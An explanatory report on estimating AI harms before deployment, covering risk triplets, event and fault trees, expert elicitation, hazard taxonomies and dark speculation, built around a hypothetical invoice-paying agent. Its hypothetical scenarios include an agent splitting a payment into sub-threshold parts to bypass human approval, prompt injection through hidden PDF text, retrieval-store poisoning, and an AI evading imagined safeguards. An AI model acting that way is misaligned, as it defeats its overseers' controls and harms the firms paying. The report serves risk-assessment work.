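# Estimating the likelihood and severity of AI harms that have not yet happened

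## Background: what it means to estimate a harm that has not happened

Pre-deployment risk assessment means judging, before an AI system goes into use, what harm it could cause, how likely that harm is and how severe it would be. For example, a company might build an AI agent for its accounts department that reads invoices, contracts and emails from suppliers, compares them with the company's orders, and can send payments from the company's bank account. Before the agent goes live, there are no past losses from which to calculate its accident rate, as a motor insurer does for cars. The company still has to decide whether to switch it on, how much it may pay without a person's approval and what to spend on safeguards. Nuclear and aerospace engineers have faced such decisions for decades, and much of the field's vocabulary comes from them.

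### Three questions about risk

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, defined risk through three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and how bad would it be? Every answer to "what can go wrong" is a scenario (s), to which they attached a probability (p) and a measure of damage (x). The risk is the whole set of these triplets:

R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, for i = 1, 2, …, N

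An assessor has to define scenarios before estimating how likely they are. The accounts agent might pay a genuine invoice twice, or it might obey an instruction that a criminal has hidden in the text of a PDF, an attack that security researchers call prompt injection. The chance of a double payment depends on the company's record-keeping, while the chance of a theft depends on how many criminals know about the agent and how easily it follows instructions from strangers. An assessor who wanted one probability that "the agent causes harm" would first have to split the question into such cases. Kaplan (1997), in *The Words of Risk Analysis*, advised starting with a very clear description of the scenario in which everything goes as planned. Here, the invoice arrives, the agent reads the amount and the account number, checks both against the order, and pays. The assessor can then ask what could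 happen instead at each step.

With invented figures, a finished list for the agent might look like this:

| Scenario | Probability in one year | Loss | Probability of a loss at least this large |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent pays a genuine invoice twice | 0.30 | €5,000 | 0.3105 |
| A hidden instruction diverts one payment | 0.01 | €200,000 | 0.0105 |
| An intruder empties the account | 0.0005 | €5 million | 0.0005 |

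The last column is a running total of the probabilities from the bottom row up, which works only if the scenarios do not overlap. Plotting these totals against the size of the loss gives what Kaplan and Garrick call a risk curve.

Many people reduce such a table to one number. TU Delft's textbook page *Definition of Risk* gives the usual formula, probability multiplied by consequences, in euros per year. Here the three products are €1,500, €2,000 and €2,500, which add up to €6,000 a year. Kaplan and Garrick found such a single number misleading, and the table shows why. The emptied account adds only slightly more to the total than the diverted payment, although it could bankrupt the company and the diverted payment would only hurt it.

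Their definition has a well-known weakness. Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 American assessment of nuclear accidents, had objected that the list of possible scenarios never ends, and that the worrying ones are those nobody has thought of. Kaplan and Garrick accepted this objection and added a category called "other". They proposed to set its probability with Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of evidence, using the years of operation without such an accident as the evidence. An unreleased AI agent has no operating record, so the theorem leaves the assessor's starting guess unchanged.

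Kaplan and Garrick also replied that any alternative to reactors has unlisted scenarios of its own, so the gap alone is not enough to choose between them. That reply is weaker for the accounts agent, because the alternative is a human clerk and companies have a very long record of clerks' mistakes.

### Hazards, threat models and scenarios

Risk analysts have never agreed on their terms. Kaplan recalled that the Society for Risk Analysis, when it was new, set up a committee to define "risk", which gave up after four years. The society's *SRA Glossary* (2020) still describes a single agreed set of definitions as unrealistic. The definitions below are close to those used in safety engineering.

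A hazard is a property of a system or its surroundings that could lead to harm. In Kaplan and Garrick's example, the hazard is the ocean. A person who crosses it in a rowboat runs a great risk, while a passenger on the liner Queen Elizabeth runs a small one, because the safeguards differ. The accounts agent's hazard is that it both reads text from strangers and can move money.

A threat model describes who or what could cause harm through a system, how, and to whom. For example, "Criminals could steal from the company by hiding instructions in invoices." A scenario narrows the threat model to a specific chain of events. In one scenario, a criminal posing as an existing supplier emails a PDF in which white text on a white background gives the agent new bank details. The agent prepares a payment of €200,000 to the new account, and an employee approves it.

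*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that "threat model" has two uses that are easy to confuse. In cybersecurity it means a list of threats to the system and to the people who depend on it. In writing about advanced AI it sometimes means the threats that the system poses to society. A security engineer would study how criminals might hijack the accounts agent. An assessor concerned with society would also ask whether criminals could use the same underlying model to forge invoices to thousands of other firms, a danger that would remain even if the company blocked every route into its own agent. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) adds that threat modelling usually assumes an adversary who means harm. The wider definition, "who or what", also covers accidents such as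 the double payment.

Likelihood is the probability that a scenario causes harm of a stated size within a stated period. Severity is the size of the harm, in deaths, money or some other stated measure. The period is easy to forget, but a probability of 1% a year becomes about 4.9% over five years if nothing else changes. With AI systems, something else usually does change, because developers replace the model. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) therefore ask assessors to write down the period, such as one year or five, and which versions of the model the estimate covers. Their framework is an adaptation for AI of probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), an engineering practice in which analysts list accident scenarios and estimate the probability and consequences of each.

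### Event trees and fault trees

An event tree sets out a scenario as a series of branches. It begins with an initiating event, and each later branch stands for whether the next thing happens. The hidden-instruction scenario has three steps:

1. During the year, a criminal sends the agent a document with a hidden instruction (A).
2. The agent obeys and prepares a payment to the criminal's account (B).
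3. The employee who approves large payments lets it through (C).

The probability of a loss is

P(loss) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

With invented values of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2, this comes to 0.01, the figure in the table above. The other branches end without a loss: no such document arrives (0.5), the agent ignores the instruction (0.45), or the employee stops the payment (0.04).

Overlooking the word "given" can lead to mistakes. Suppose the employee misses only 2% of faulty payments in ordinary work. Using 0.02 in the last step would give a yearly probability of 0.001, which is ten times too low. The faulty payments in this scenario are harder to catch than ordinary ones, because a criminal has designed the document to look right and the employee is reading the same document that misled the agent. NASA's *Multi Purpose Habitat PRA Training* describes a similar problem in hardware,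 where two valves on backup lines are alike in design, manufacture and workload. Both fail together more often than their separate failure rates would suggest, because one cause can disable both. A company that replaced the employee with a second AI model from the same developer might create a similar weakness.

Attackers also learn from failed attempts. Touzet and colleagues describe a detector of phishing, the use of fake messages to trick people into giving something away. A simple model treats each attack as independent, with the same odds of success. It underestimates the chance of an eventual breach because real attackers use the failure of their first hundred attempts to design the next.

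A fault tree runs in the opposite direction, from the harm back to its causes, and joins the causes with AND and OR. The company's money reaches a criminal if the agent prepares a false payment AND the employee approves it, OR if an intruder steals the agent's banking password. The agent prepares a false payment if it obeys a hidden instruction OR accepts a forged invoice as genuine. Analysts then look for minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures that are enough to cause the harm. The stolen password is a minimal cut set by itself, so a sensible company would fix that weakness first. Analysts often combine the two diagrams, using the event tree for the sequence of events and a fault tree behind each safeguard for the probability that it fails.

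### What a capability test contributes

Some of the numbers in such a tree can come from tests. The company might feed the agent 200 documents with hidden instructions and find that it obeys the instructions in 20 of them. That 10% is evidence about one step, P(B given A). The test doesn't measure how many criminals will try, which companies they will choose, whether the employee will notice, or whether the bank can recall the money. Two companies could install the same agent and face very different risks if only one of them caps automatic payments at €500.

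Touzet and colleagues write that a model's capabilities are "sources of risks, not risks themselves". A capability score is an input to a risk estimate, which must be expressed in terms of likelihood and harm. Ziosi and colleagues also say that capability assessments alone cannot express risk, and they find little guidance on how to use the results of these assessments in a wider estimate.

The 10% may also be wrong as an estimate of its own step. Wisakanto and colleagues argue that capability tests establish only a lower bound, since a tester who fails to draw out a behaviour has not shown that it is absent. A criminal with a month to try may find wording that works far more often than the testers' did.

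### Chance and lack of knowledge

Two kinds of uncertainty surround that 10%. Even if the true rate were exactly 10% for every document, the agent would obey none of the next ten hidden instructions about a third of the time, and at least one the rest of the time. Further testing does not remove this chance variation. The assessor also does not know the true rate, which might be 2% or 40% against a determined criminal. Better tests can reduce this second uncertainty. The American nuclear regulator, the NRC, calls the randomness of events "aleatory" and uncertainty in how analysts have built the risk model "epistemic".

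Kaplan and Garrick distinguish frequency, which is the result of repeated trials, real or imagined, from probability, which is a degree of confidence. They define the scale of confidence using a basket of 1,000 numbered coupons. Calling an event 63.2% probable means being as confident of it as of drawing a coupon numbered 632 or lower. An assessor can then state a probability about a frequency. For the accounts agent, this might be "I am 50% sure that the rate is below 10%, and 90% sure that it is below 40%". If the other two steps are unchanged, the yearly probability of a loss is 1% at a rate of 10% and 4% at a rate of 40%. A decision-maker who saw only the 1% would not know how uncertain that estimate is.

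For advanced AI, Touzet and colleagues judge that lack of knowledge is the larger part of the uncertainty. Historical data are scarce, and outside researchers often cannot examine the models. Developers also produce a model by fitting billions of values to data, so they have no blueprint for predicting its behaviour. Kaplan and Garrick would still use probabilities here, because in their view a person with too little data has nothing else to use. They also claimed that two rational people with the same evidence must arrive at the same probability curve. That may hold for ideal reasoners, but Dalkey (1969) observed in *The Delphi Method* that experts with apparently equal credentials are likely to give quite different answers to the same question.

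### Calibration and structured judgement

When experts disagree, a decision-maker needs a way to tell whose estimates to trust. One test is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, apply it to ranges. An expert who gives 80% ranges for ten quantities is perfectly calibrated if eight of the ranges contain the true value, and overconfident if only five do. Because an expert could capture the true value every time by giving uselessly wide ranges, Hemming and colleagues also score how narrow the ranges are and how close each best estimate is to the true value.

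This test doesn't work for rare harms. Suppose assessors give each of 100 AI systems a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a disaster in the coming year. If they are right, the chance of a year without a disaster is 99%. If the true risk is ten times higher, that chance is still about 90%, so a year without a disaster hardly distinguishes good assessors from bad ones. Researchers have to measure calibration on other questions, whose answers they can learn, and hope that the skill carries over. Hemming and colleagues asked 76 people about 14 future events on the Great Barrier Reef, such as the number of turtle strandings, and scored their answers once the data were available. Pooled group estimates were almost always more accurate than individual ones.

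Pooling estimates can go wrong when people meet and talk. Dalkey lists three problems: the influence of whoever talks most, discussion that has little to do with the question, and pressure to conform. The Delphi method is meant to reduce all three. Khodyakov (2023) traces it to the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, in the early 1950s. Experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, receive a controlled summary of the group's answers, and answer again. The organiser takes a statistical summary of the final round, such as the median, as the group's view. In RAND's 1968 experiments, face-to-face discussion made group estimates less accurate more often than not, while the anonymous procedure made them more accurate more often than not. However, the participants were students answering almanac-style questions, which is a very different task from experts judging a technology without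 precedent.

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a variant of Delphi that restores discussion between experts, led by a facilitator. Each expert investigates the question and privately gives a lower bound, an upper bound and a best estimate. The experts then compare their answers and discuss the evidence. This also reveals differences in how they read the question. For the accounts agent, one expert may have counted money that the bank later recovers as a loss, and another may not. Each expert then makes a second private estimate, and the organiser combines these mathematically, so the experts don't have to reach a consensus. *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* used the protocol to estimate whether published social science findings would hold up when others repeated the work. Participants can also use the protocol to propose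 what to estimate. In the *Horizon Scan of Emerging Issues at the Intersection of National Security, AI and Human Performance Enhancement*, 33 participants from eight countries proposed issues, scored them privately, discussed them and scored them again.

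## How guided brainstorming produces threat scenarios for one system

An expert panel can estimate only the scenarios it is given. If nobody on the accounts agent's team thinks of a criminal stealing by tampering with the supplier records, the panel won't estimate the probability of that theft, however well calibrated the experts are. Guided ideation is brainstorming steered by a taxonomy, guide words, questions or examples. Teams use it to list more scenarios before anyone attaches numbers to them.

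Wisakanto and colleagues give a detailed procedure for this in their PRA for AI framework. PRA for AI also publishes the procedure as a spreadsheet. The November 2024 release was an alpha version, and a full case study was planned but not yet included, so this section uses the accounts agent as an example instead.

### Recording the system and scanning its aspects

The assessors begin by describing the system on a form, which covers the assessment period, the system versions, their level of access and their assumptions. For the accounts agent, they might write that they can send it test documents but cannot inspect the underlying model, and that an employee approves every payment above €10,000. They might add that the agent keeps supplier correspondence in a searchable store and consults it before paying. If the company later raises the approval limit to €50,000, anyone rereading the assessment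 can see which scenarios depended on the old limit.

The team also chooses how deep to go, from a quick look at a few groups of characteristics to a full study of how harms might spread. For ordinary use, Wisakanto and colleagues recommend rating whole groups, using the individual characteristics as prompts, and including combinations.

PRA for AI's *A Taxonomy for More Comprehensive AI Hazard Identification* calls these characteristics "aspects" and lists 61 of them, in ten groups under four categories. Capabilities are what the system can do, such as planning or using software tools. Domain knowledge is expertise that could enable harm, for example in cybersecurity. Affordances are the inputs, settings and surroundings that let the system act, including its access rights. Impact domains are what can be harmed, namely individuals, society and the biosphere.

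Two further levels list clusters of hazards and individual hazards. These entries are only illustrations, and assessors have to add entries that fit their own system. They can borrow ideas from older catalogues, such as MITRE ATT&CK, a public list of hackers' techniques. From its entry for phishing, they might get the idea of fraudulent messages that an AI system tailors to one recipient.

Many of the 61 aspects have little to do with invoices. The team can dismiss "Physical Actuation" and "Species Adaptation & Ecosystem" in seconds and spend longer on "Autonomous Data Management", "Pathfinding" and "Access Control". Within each aspect, Wisakanto and colleagues tell assessors to start with the routes to harm that look most severe, judging by the literature and well-known threat models. This saves time, but it means assessors use a rough first guess at severity to choose which scenarios get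 a proper estimate.

### From prompts to scenarios

For each aspect, the assessor carries out a "bottleneck analysis", which means holding everything else about the system fixed, imagining that aspect at the highest level it could plausibly reach, and looking for the point at which a new route to harm opens. One aspect is "World Model Richness", which is roughly how well a system predicts what will happen in the world. The framework divides it into nine levels. At level 3, a system accurately predicts the direct consequences of its own outputs, so an accounts agent could foresee that a payment above €10,000 will wait for approval. At level 6, a system also models how others behave, so the agent might predict which payments the employee approves without reading. The upper levels are less useful. Level 8, for example, includes extending the world model to "alternate planes of existence", and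 it is hard to see how anyone could test for that.

The assessor then considers harms from incompetence, in which the system fails at something people want, and harms from competence, in which it succeeds at something they don't want. Paying an invoice twice would be incompetence on the agent's part. Wisakanto and colleagues expect competence to cause the larger harms and point out that common measures such as accuracy mostly detect incompetence. They also ask about systems that combine the two, being good at planning but bad at understanding why a rule exists.

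Participants can also consider aspects in pairs. Two aspects together may create a route to harm that neither creates alone, or they may worsen or change a harm already on the list. For the accounts agent, pairing "Pathfinding", the ability to find a route to a goal, with "Access Control", and asking what the agent might do too well, produces a split-payment scenario. The company has told the agent to avoid late fees. An invoice for €45,000 is due tomorrow, and approval usually takes two days. The agent sends five payments of €9,000, each below the approval limit. The employee who would have seen the invoice has learned that the goods are defective and was about to refuse payment. The scenario involves no criminal, and the agent has done what its instructions literally required.

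Another way to find scenarios is to build a chain of events. PRA for AI's *A Framework for Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems* gives examples of events that could start one: a user gets around the system's safeguards, further training changes its behaviour, or it invents important information.

Assessors can build chains forwards, from an aspect to a harm, with the help of event trees. They can also build them backwards, from a harm to the aspects that would make it possible, with the help of fault trees. Wisakanto and colleagues divide each chain into six elements. In their own example, an attacker plants a document in the store of texts that an AI system consults, and the system later retrieves it and forwards confidential data. The accounts agent has a similar store, so the aspect "Autonomous Data Management" leads forwards to a similar chain:

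| Element | Poisoned-document scenario |
|---|---|
| Source aspect | Autonomous Data Management: the agent files incoming documents by itself |
| Hazard next to the source | A criminal can put a false statement into the company's records |
| Intermediate step | The agent stores a forged letter with new bank details |
| Propagation operator | Adversarial exploitation: someone shapes the inputs to cause harm |
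| Hazard next to the harm | The agent pays a genuine invoice into the criminal's account |
| Terminal aspect | Economic & Opportunities, the nearest fit, since the taxonomy has no separate place for a company's losses |

The scenario begins in March, when a criminal emails a letter that appears to come from a real supplier and announces a new bank account. The agent files the letter. In April the supplier sends a genuine invoice for €200,000. The agent looks up the supplier, finds the newer account number and prepares the payment. The employee compares the invoice with the order, sees that they match, and approves the payment. A careful employee might have noticed something odd about the document in the earlier hidden-instruction scenario, but here the invoice is real and the employee never sees the letter.

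Working backwards from an impact domain produces a different kind of scenario. Under "Economic & Opportunities", an assessor might write "lorry drivers do not get their wages on Friday" and ask how an accounts agent could contribute to that. In one possible scenario, the drivers' employer, a small haulage firm, has no cash because forty customers withheld payment in the same week. The firm had changed banks, and the customers' accounts agents treated the new account as a sign of fraud. All forty agents run on the same underlying model, which its developer had just updated to flag changed bank details more readily.

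The idea that forty agents fail together comes from one of the framework's 26 propagation operators, which are short descriptions of how a harm can spread, grow or change as it moves through society. "Correlation" describes harms that appear when many copies make the same decision, and that tests of a single copy would miss. "Accrual" describes an event that is unlikely in any one month but becomes likely over several years. The assessor applies an operator to an existing chain and checks whether a new scenario results. The company that commissioned the assessment loses nothing in the haulage scenario, so a team that started from the company's own losses would probably never write it.

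Finally, the assessor can consult a table of example harms for each group of aspects at each of six severity levels. For the reasoning group, the least severe example of harmful competence is a new scam that criminals use a few times to steal about $20 million. The most severe is a system that disempowers humanity. At each level, the assessor can ask what would have to change for the accounts agent to cause that much harm. The lowest level starts at one death or $10 million in damage. One diverted payment would not reach it, but a criminal who sent similar letters to fifty firms that use the same agent might. Wisakanto and colleagues warn that assessors may anchor on the examples they see and overlook unconventional risks.

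### Epistemic bootstrapping

None of these chains has happened to this agent, so the assessor needs some reason to believe each link. Wisakanto and colleagues propose "epistemic bootstrapping", in which the assessor starts from what is confidently known about a limited case and extends the reasoning step by step to less certain ones.

In the company's test, the agent obeyed 20 of 200 hidden instructions. This is good evidence of how it handles untrustworthy text in a newly arrived document, but weaker evidence that it would believe a false statement in a stored letter, which another test could check. The scenario also assumes that criminals will discover the weakness. For evidence of this, the team might look at how quickly invoice fraudsters have adopted other tricks. There is much less evidence that forty firms' agents would fail in the same week. The team would have to find out how many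 firms use the model and whether its updates reach all of them at once. For each scenario, the assessor records the evidence, the assumptions, and how much the result would change if an assumption were wrong.

This lets a reviewer see and challenge the weak links, but it does not strengthen them. A scenario four steps from the nearest test still depends on four judgements. The procedure also favours hazards that resemble known ones, because the assessor would have no starting point for a failure unlike anything in the tests or the literature.

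### What other guides make an assessor ask

Chemical engineers have used guide words since the 1960s in hazard and operability studies, or HAZOP. The team takes one step of a process, states how it should go, and combines that statement with guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse". For the accounts agent, the statement might be "the agent pays the invoiced amount into the supplier's account on the due date".

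| Guide word | Possible deviation |
|---|---|
| No | The supplier receives nothing |
| More | The agent misreads a decimal point and pays €200,000 for a €2,000 invoice |
| Part of | The agent pays the price but leaves out the tax |
| Other than | The money goes into someone else's account |
| Reverse | The agent asks the supplier to refund a correct payment |
| Early | The agent pays before the goods arrive |

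The team then looks for the causes and consequences of each deviation. With "other than", the team would find the poisoned document once someone asked how the wrong account number got into the records. The split payment is harder to find, because the full amount reaches the right account on the right day. The team would catch it only if its description of the step also mentioned approval. HAZOP therefore depends on how completely people can describe what is supposed to happen, and this is easier to describe for a pipe than for an agent with general instructions.

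In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which the safety researcher Nancy Leveson developed, the assessor diagrams who controls what and what feedback each controller receives. For each control action, the assessor asks when taking it would be unsafe and when not taking it would be. The assessor also asks whether the action could come too early, too late or in the wrong order, and whether it could stop too soon or go on too long. The employee's approval of a payment, for example, is unsafe if the account number is wrong, so the team would ask why the employee might approve it anyway. Perhaps the approval screen shows the supplier's name and the amount but not the account number. That would be simple to fix, but a team that thought only about the AI model's capabilities could easily miss it.

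In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) applied STPA to a published sketch of a safety argument for an AI agent working inside the company that built it. Mylius listed unsafe control actions and then traced how some of them could occur.

SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, starts from attackers. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes its method, which combines an actor, a target and a "vector", or type of attack. For cyberattacks, SaferAI takes the actors from a five-level scale that runs from amateur hackers to the most capable states, the targets from government lists of critical infrastructure, and the vectors from a study of real incidents. This gives 560 combinations. SaferAI removes unrealistic ones, such as amateurs attacking well-guarded defence sites, and favours those with historical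 precedents, plus a few novel ones for variety. From what remains, it chooses scenarios in which AI could matter most, by supplying a crucial skill, allowing many more attacks, or making a new kind of attack possible. Cybersecurity experts check the selection.

For the accounts agent, this method would quickly lead to "an organised criminal group, a mid-sized manufacturer, forged bank details", which is the poisoned document scenario again. It would be less likely to lead to the split payment or the unpaid drivers, because neither involves an attacker. Murray and colleagues intend their method to cover loss of control over AI systems, but they don't claim that it works for diffuse harms that cascade over time, such as labour market disruption.

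Language models can work with any of these guides. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend using the models as an extra source of ideas, provided that people select from the output. A team could give a model the description of the accounts agent and the 61 aspects, ask for ten scenarios per aspect, and have 610 scenarios in an afternoon. Someone would then have to read them all, and many would probably be similar. If the brainstorming model comes from the same developer as the accounts agent, it might also overlook the agent's weaknesses, for the same reason that two valves of one design can fail together. Experiments are needed to measure how many more threats people find with any of these guides.

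### Dark speculation

Even a team that used every guide would not know how many scenarios were still missing. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) treats this as the main obstacle to estimating catastrophic harm from AI. The economist Frank Knight used "uncertainty" for situations in which people can list the possible events but cannot assign probabilities to them. Carpenter and colleagues think advanced AI is a harder case, because nobody can list all the possible events.

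A regulator who worries that a new drug will damage the liver already knows what liver damage looks like, and mostly needs to find out how often the drug will cause it. For advanced AI, the "event space", meaning the set of catastrophes to which someone might assign probabilities, is largely empty because few have been described. People can assign probabilities only to events that have been described well enough to tell apart.

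When people imagine what could go wrong, they tend to rely on past incidents. The writer Nassim Taleb named one form of this the Lucretius problem, the belief that nothing can be worse than the worst event on record. A company that has never lost more than €50,000 to invoice fraud might treat that as the most it can lose, even though its new agent can send much larger sums.

Carpenter and colleagues take their remedy from terrorism insurance. A US government programme has asked insurers to estimate their losses from a car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta, at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday, with a stated quantity of radioactive caesium and a light wind from the south-west. No such attack had ever happened, but an insurer can use the place, time and wind direction to work out which insured buildings and workers would be affected.

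"Dark speculation" would turn such exercises into a routine with six steps:

1. An agency, which could be an insurer, a non-profit or a government body, writes one detailed story of a catastrophe.
2. A separate group of underwriters, the people who price risks for insurers, estimates how likely the story is within a given period and how much it would cost.
3. Meanwhile, the underwriters update their estimates for catastrophes that have really happened.
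4. The agency combines all the figures into a new estimate of the total risk.
5. It publishes the story and the estimate.
6. It writes the next story, and the cycle repeats.

Each story has to say who or what acts (a person, a machine or nature), what they do and in what order. The most useful stories also include a turning point where a different action would have prevented the loss. In the poisoned-document scenario, someone could have called the supplier on a number already on file before accepting the new bank details. Defenders can then see where to intervene, and the underwriters can also price the version in which someone makes the call.

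### The formal model

Carpenter and colleagues sort risks into three classes: observed (O), imagined but not yet observed (I), and those that "God alone knows" (SDS, from the Latin *solus Deus scit*). The last class resembles Kaplan and Garrick's category "other". A new story moves a risk from SDS to I, and a real catastrophe can move one from I to O. The total risk is the sum of the three:

X(t) = X_O(t) + X_I(t) + X_SDS(t)

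For each single risk k, the model follows gains and losses over time:

Xₖ(t) = αₖt + σₖw(t) − (Zₖ₁ + Zₖ₂ + … + Zₖ_N)

The first term is a steady trend and the second is random drift. The bracket contains the losses from the N catastrophes that have struck by time t. They arrive at an average rate of λₖ per year, and the chance of another does not depend on how long ago the last one occurred. Each causes a loss Z, whose average is ξₖ. This is a Lévy process, so analysts can add up the sudden jumps from different risks and separate them from the gradual changes, which dark speculation does not cover.

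A risk's expected yearly loss from jumps is λₖ × ξₖ. Adding the underwriters' estimates of this product for every observed and imagined risk gives the jump part of what Carpenter and colleagues call the process-knowable risk estimate:

Estimate = Σ_O λ̂ₖξ̂ₖ + Σ_I λ̂ₖξ̂ₖ

The hats mark estimated values. The third class is missing because nobody can estimate it.

They then compare this with the figure of an analyst who does not speculate. Such a person still notices some imagined risks in the ordinary course of work, and πₖ is the probability of noticing risk k. On average, this analyst's figure differs from the speculators' by

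Σ_I (πₖ − 1) λ̂ₖξ̂ₖ

which is negative whenever the analyst misses anything. Suppose the underwriters give the poisoned-document scenario a rate of 0.01 per year and a loss of €200,000, or €2,000 a year on average. An analyst with a one-in-four chance of noticing it counts €500 on average, which is €1,500 too little by the speculators' reckoning.

The analyst also understates how much losses can vary from year to year. Each imagined risk adds λ̂ₖ(sₖ² + ξ̂ₖ²) to the variance of yearly losses, where sₖ² is the variance in the size of a single loss. If every loss is exactly €200,000, the speculators estimate a standard deviation of €20,000 a year, while the analyst estimates €10,000.

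These results depend heavily on the standard of comparison. Carpenter and colleagues measure the analyst's error against the speculators' estimate, so the formula gives the distance between two opinions and cannot show which is nearer the truth. If the real rate of the poisoned-document theft were 0.001 per year, the true average loss would be €200, and the analyst who counted €500 would be much closer than the underwriters, who put it at €2,000. The model allows for mistakes in the underwriters' loss figures but assumes that they average out to zero, so they make the estimate less precise without pushing it up or down.

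Carpenter and colleagues consider what happens if people exaggerate. A frightening story might push the total over a threshold at which a regulator would ban or delay a system, especially in early rounds, when few other estimates balance it. Their main safeguard is to keep the writers apart from the underwriters, who can read the story sceptically and give it a probability near zero. This works if the underwriters become more sceptical as the stories become more extreme. If they share the writers' fears, an analyst who never heard the story may judge the risk better than either group.

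The model also includes a rule for when to stop. Another round is worth its cost if

cost of the story + cost of underwriting ≤ ΔL + ΔM + ΔO

Here ΔL is the value of knowing the average and variance of losses more accurately, ΔM is the value of new ways to prevent harm, and ΔO is the value of keeping options open. Speculation is most valuable in the early rounds, and where ordinary analysts are bad at noticing new risks. But the right-hand side depends on a story that nobody has thought of yet, so an agency would have to guess its value, perhaps from how much the last few rounds had added. PRA for AI has no formula for this. The assessors decide when they have looked at an aspect for long enough, and write down why.

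Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that other assumptions are open to doubt. The model treats each catastrophe as independent of the last, but attacks often come in waves after someone finds a new weakness. An AI system that wanted to escape human control might also avoid the harms that people had imagined and choose others, so Carpenter and colleagues suggest keeping some scenarios private. Keeping them private conflicts with publishing every story, and the same risk is a reason for caution about using language models to write the stories. A team with a hundred stories may also come to believe that little is missing. Carpenter and colleagues offer no trial of the full cycle for AI, and argue that running it is the best way to find out whether it is useful.

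### Breadth and depth

Developing one scenario in detail leaves less time to look for others, and Wisakanto and colleagues choose breadth. They prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. This approach produces a very long list of possibilities. The 61 aspects form 1,830 pairs, and assessors can apply 26 propagation operators to whatever they find. Working with the ten groups reduces the pairs to 45, but each group is broad. Murray and colleagues describe the result as systematic but a "potentially overwhelming choice of scenarios". They model a smaller selection in more detail because they want to estimate every step.

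Detail also has drawbacks. Breaking "the criminal gets the money" into smaller steps makes each one easier to estimate and lets a test result inform the step it applies to. But an expert who estimates the theft as a whole can draw on everything they know about how such thefts succeed, while a list of steps limits them to one route. Different experts may also picture different attacks as they work through the steps, so multiplying their answers could give a probability for an attack that makes no sense. Murray and colleagues therefore stop splitting a step once an expert can estimate it, and leave out any step the attack doesn't need. They also keep a step whole if there are good data on how often it succeeds but little on how.

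For a company with one accounts agent, it makes sense to scan widely first and then work out in detail the few scenarios that could change a decision. The poisoned document is a reason to confirm new bank details by telephone. The split payment is a reason to limit the total the agent can pay each supplier in a week, rather than the size of each payment. The unpaid drivers may not change anything this company does, but the developer of the underlying model would have good reason to study that scenario before next updating the model.

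## Experiments on whether guidance finds more of the threats

Suppose two teams brainstorm about the accounts agent. The first has no guide and lists 30 threats, 25 of which are variations on invoice fraud. The second works through a taxonomy and lists 20, including the split payment. The first team has listed more threats, but raters might prefer the second team's list for quality, meaning how plausible, severe or novel its threats are. A company would care most about coverage, the share of the important threats that a team has found.

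Most experiments measure the number and quality of the threats that participants find. Measuring coverage, the share of all threats that they find, requires a complete list of threats, and no such list exists for a new AI system.

### A fault tree with missing branches

One way around this problem is to study a familiar machine. In *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted in 2012), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein used a car that fails to start. Their full diagram had six named causes (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition, engine and mischief) and a seventh branch for "all other problems". Some participants saw a version with three of the six named causes removed. All participants imagined 100 trips delayed by a car that would not start, and divided them among the branches they saw. The researchers warned them in the instructions that the named causes probably did not cover everything.

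People who noticed the gap should have moved the missing causes' share into "all other problems". Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, give the results:

| Participants | Branches removed | "Other" on the full tree | "Other" on the pruned tree | What it should have been |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
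| Mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The students who saw a pruned tree mostly assigned the removed causes' share of failures to the causes still listed. In a second study, people who saw a pruned tree also gave a lower overall probability that a car would fail to start.

The mechanics, who had about 15 years of experience on average, adjusted for the gaps a little better than the students did, although Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive to the gaps as lay people. With the same three branches missing, the students moved about a sixth of the missing share into "other", and the mechanics moved about two-fifths. There were only 13 mechanics in one group and 16 in the other, so the difference could be chance. But in a later experiment, reported in *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject were also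 less biased by a pruned tree, though they still did not adjust fully.

Fischhoff and colleagues also found that a cause seemed more important when they drew it as two branches of the tree instead of one. A taxonomy of AI hazards could affect an assessor in the same way. For example, PRA for AI's taxonomy has no separate category for a company's own losses, so a team using it might give those losses too little weight without noticing.

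The right-hand column of the table comes from people who saw the full tree, not from garage records. The experiment therefore measured whether people were consistent, and the full-tree group may itself have been wrong about cars. It also tested whether people notice gaps in a list, not whether they find more threats with a list than with a blank page.

### Groups and examples

People who brainstorm aloud in a group produce fewer ideas than the same number of people who work alone and then pool their lists. The psychologists Michael Diehl and Wolfgang Stroebe published experiments on why in 1987. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026) cites their work on "production blocking", which happens because only one person can speak at a time while the others wait. People also hold back ideas because they fear what the group will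 think. A team assessing the accounts agent could avoid both problems by writing scenarios privately before anyone speaks, as experts in the IDEA protocol do with their first estimates.

Govers and colleagues come closest to directly testing guided brainstorming about AI. They ran ten workshops with 54 people. Six of the teams discussed a chatbot companion. Two of these had a blank canvas, two used the Futures Wheel, in which participants keep asking what would happen next, and two used Empathy Mapping, in which they imagine what a particular person affected by the system would see, think and feel. The structured methods did clearly better, so the researchers dropped the blank canvas for the remaining four workshops, on a medical AI system for allocating donor kidneys.

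But only two teams used each method, so one unusually talkative or well-informed team could produce such a difference. One team in each pair also had help from an AI tool.

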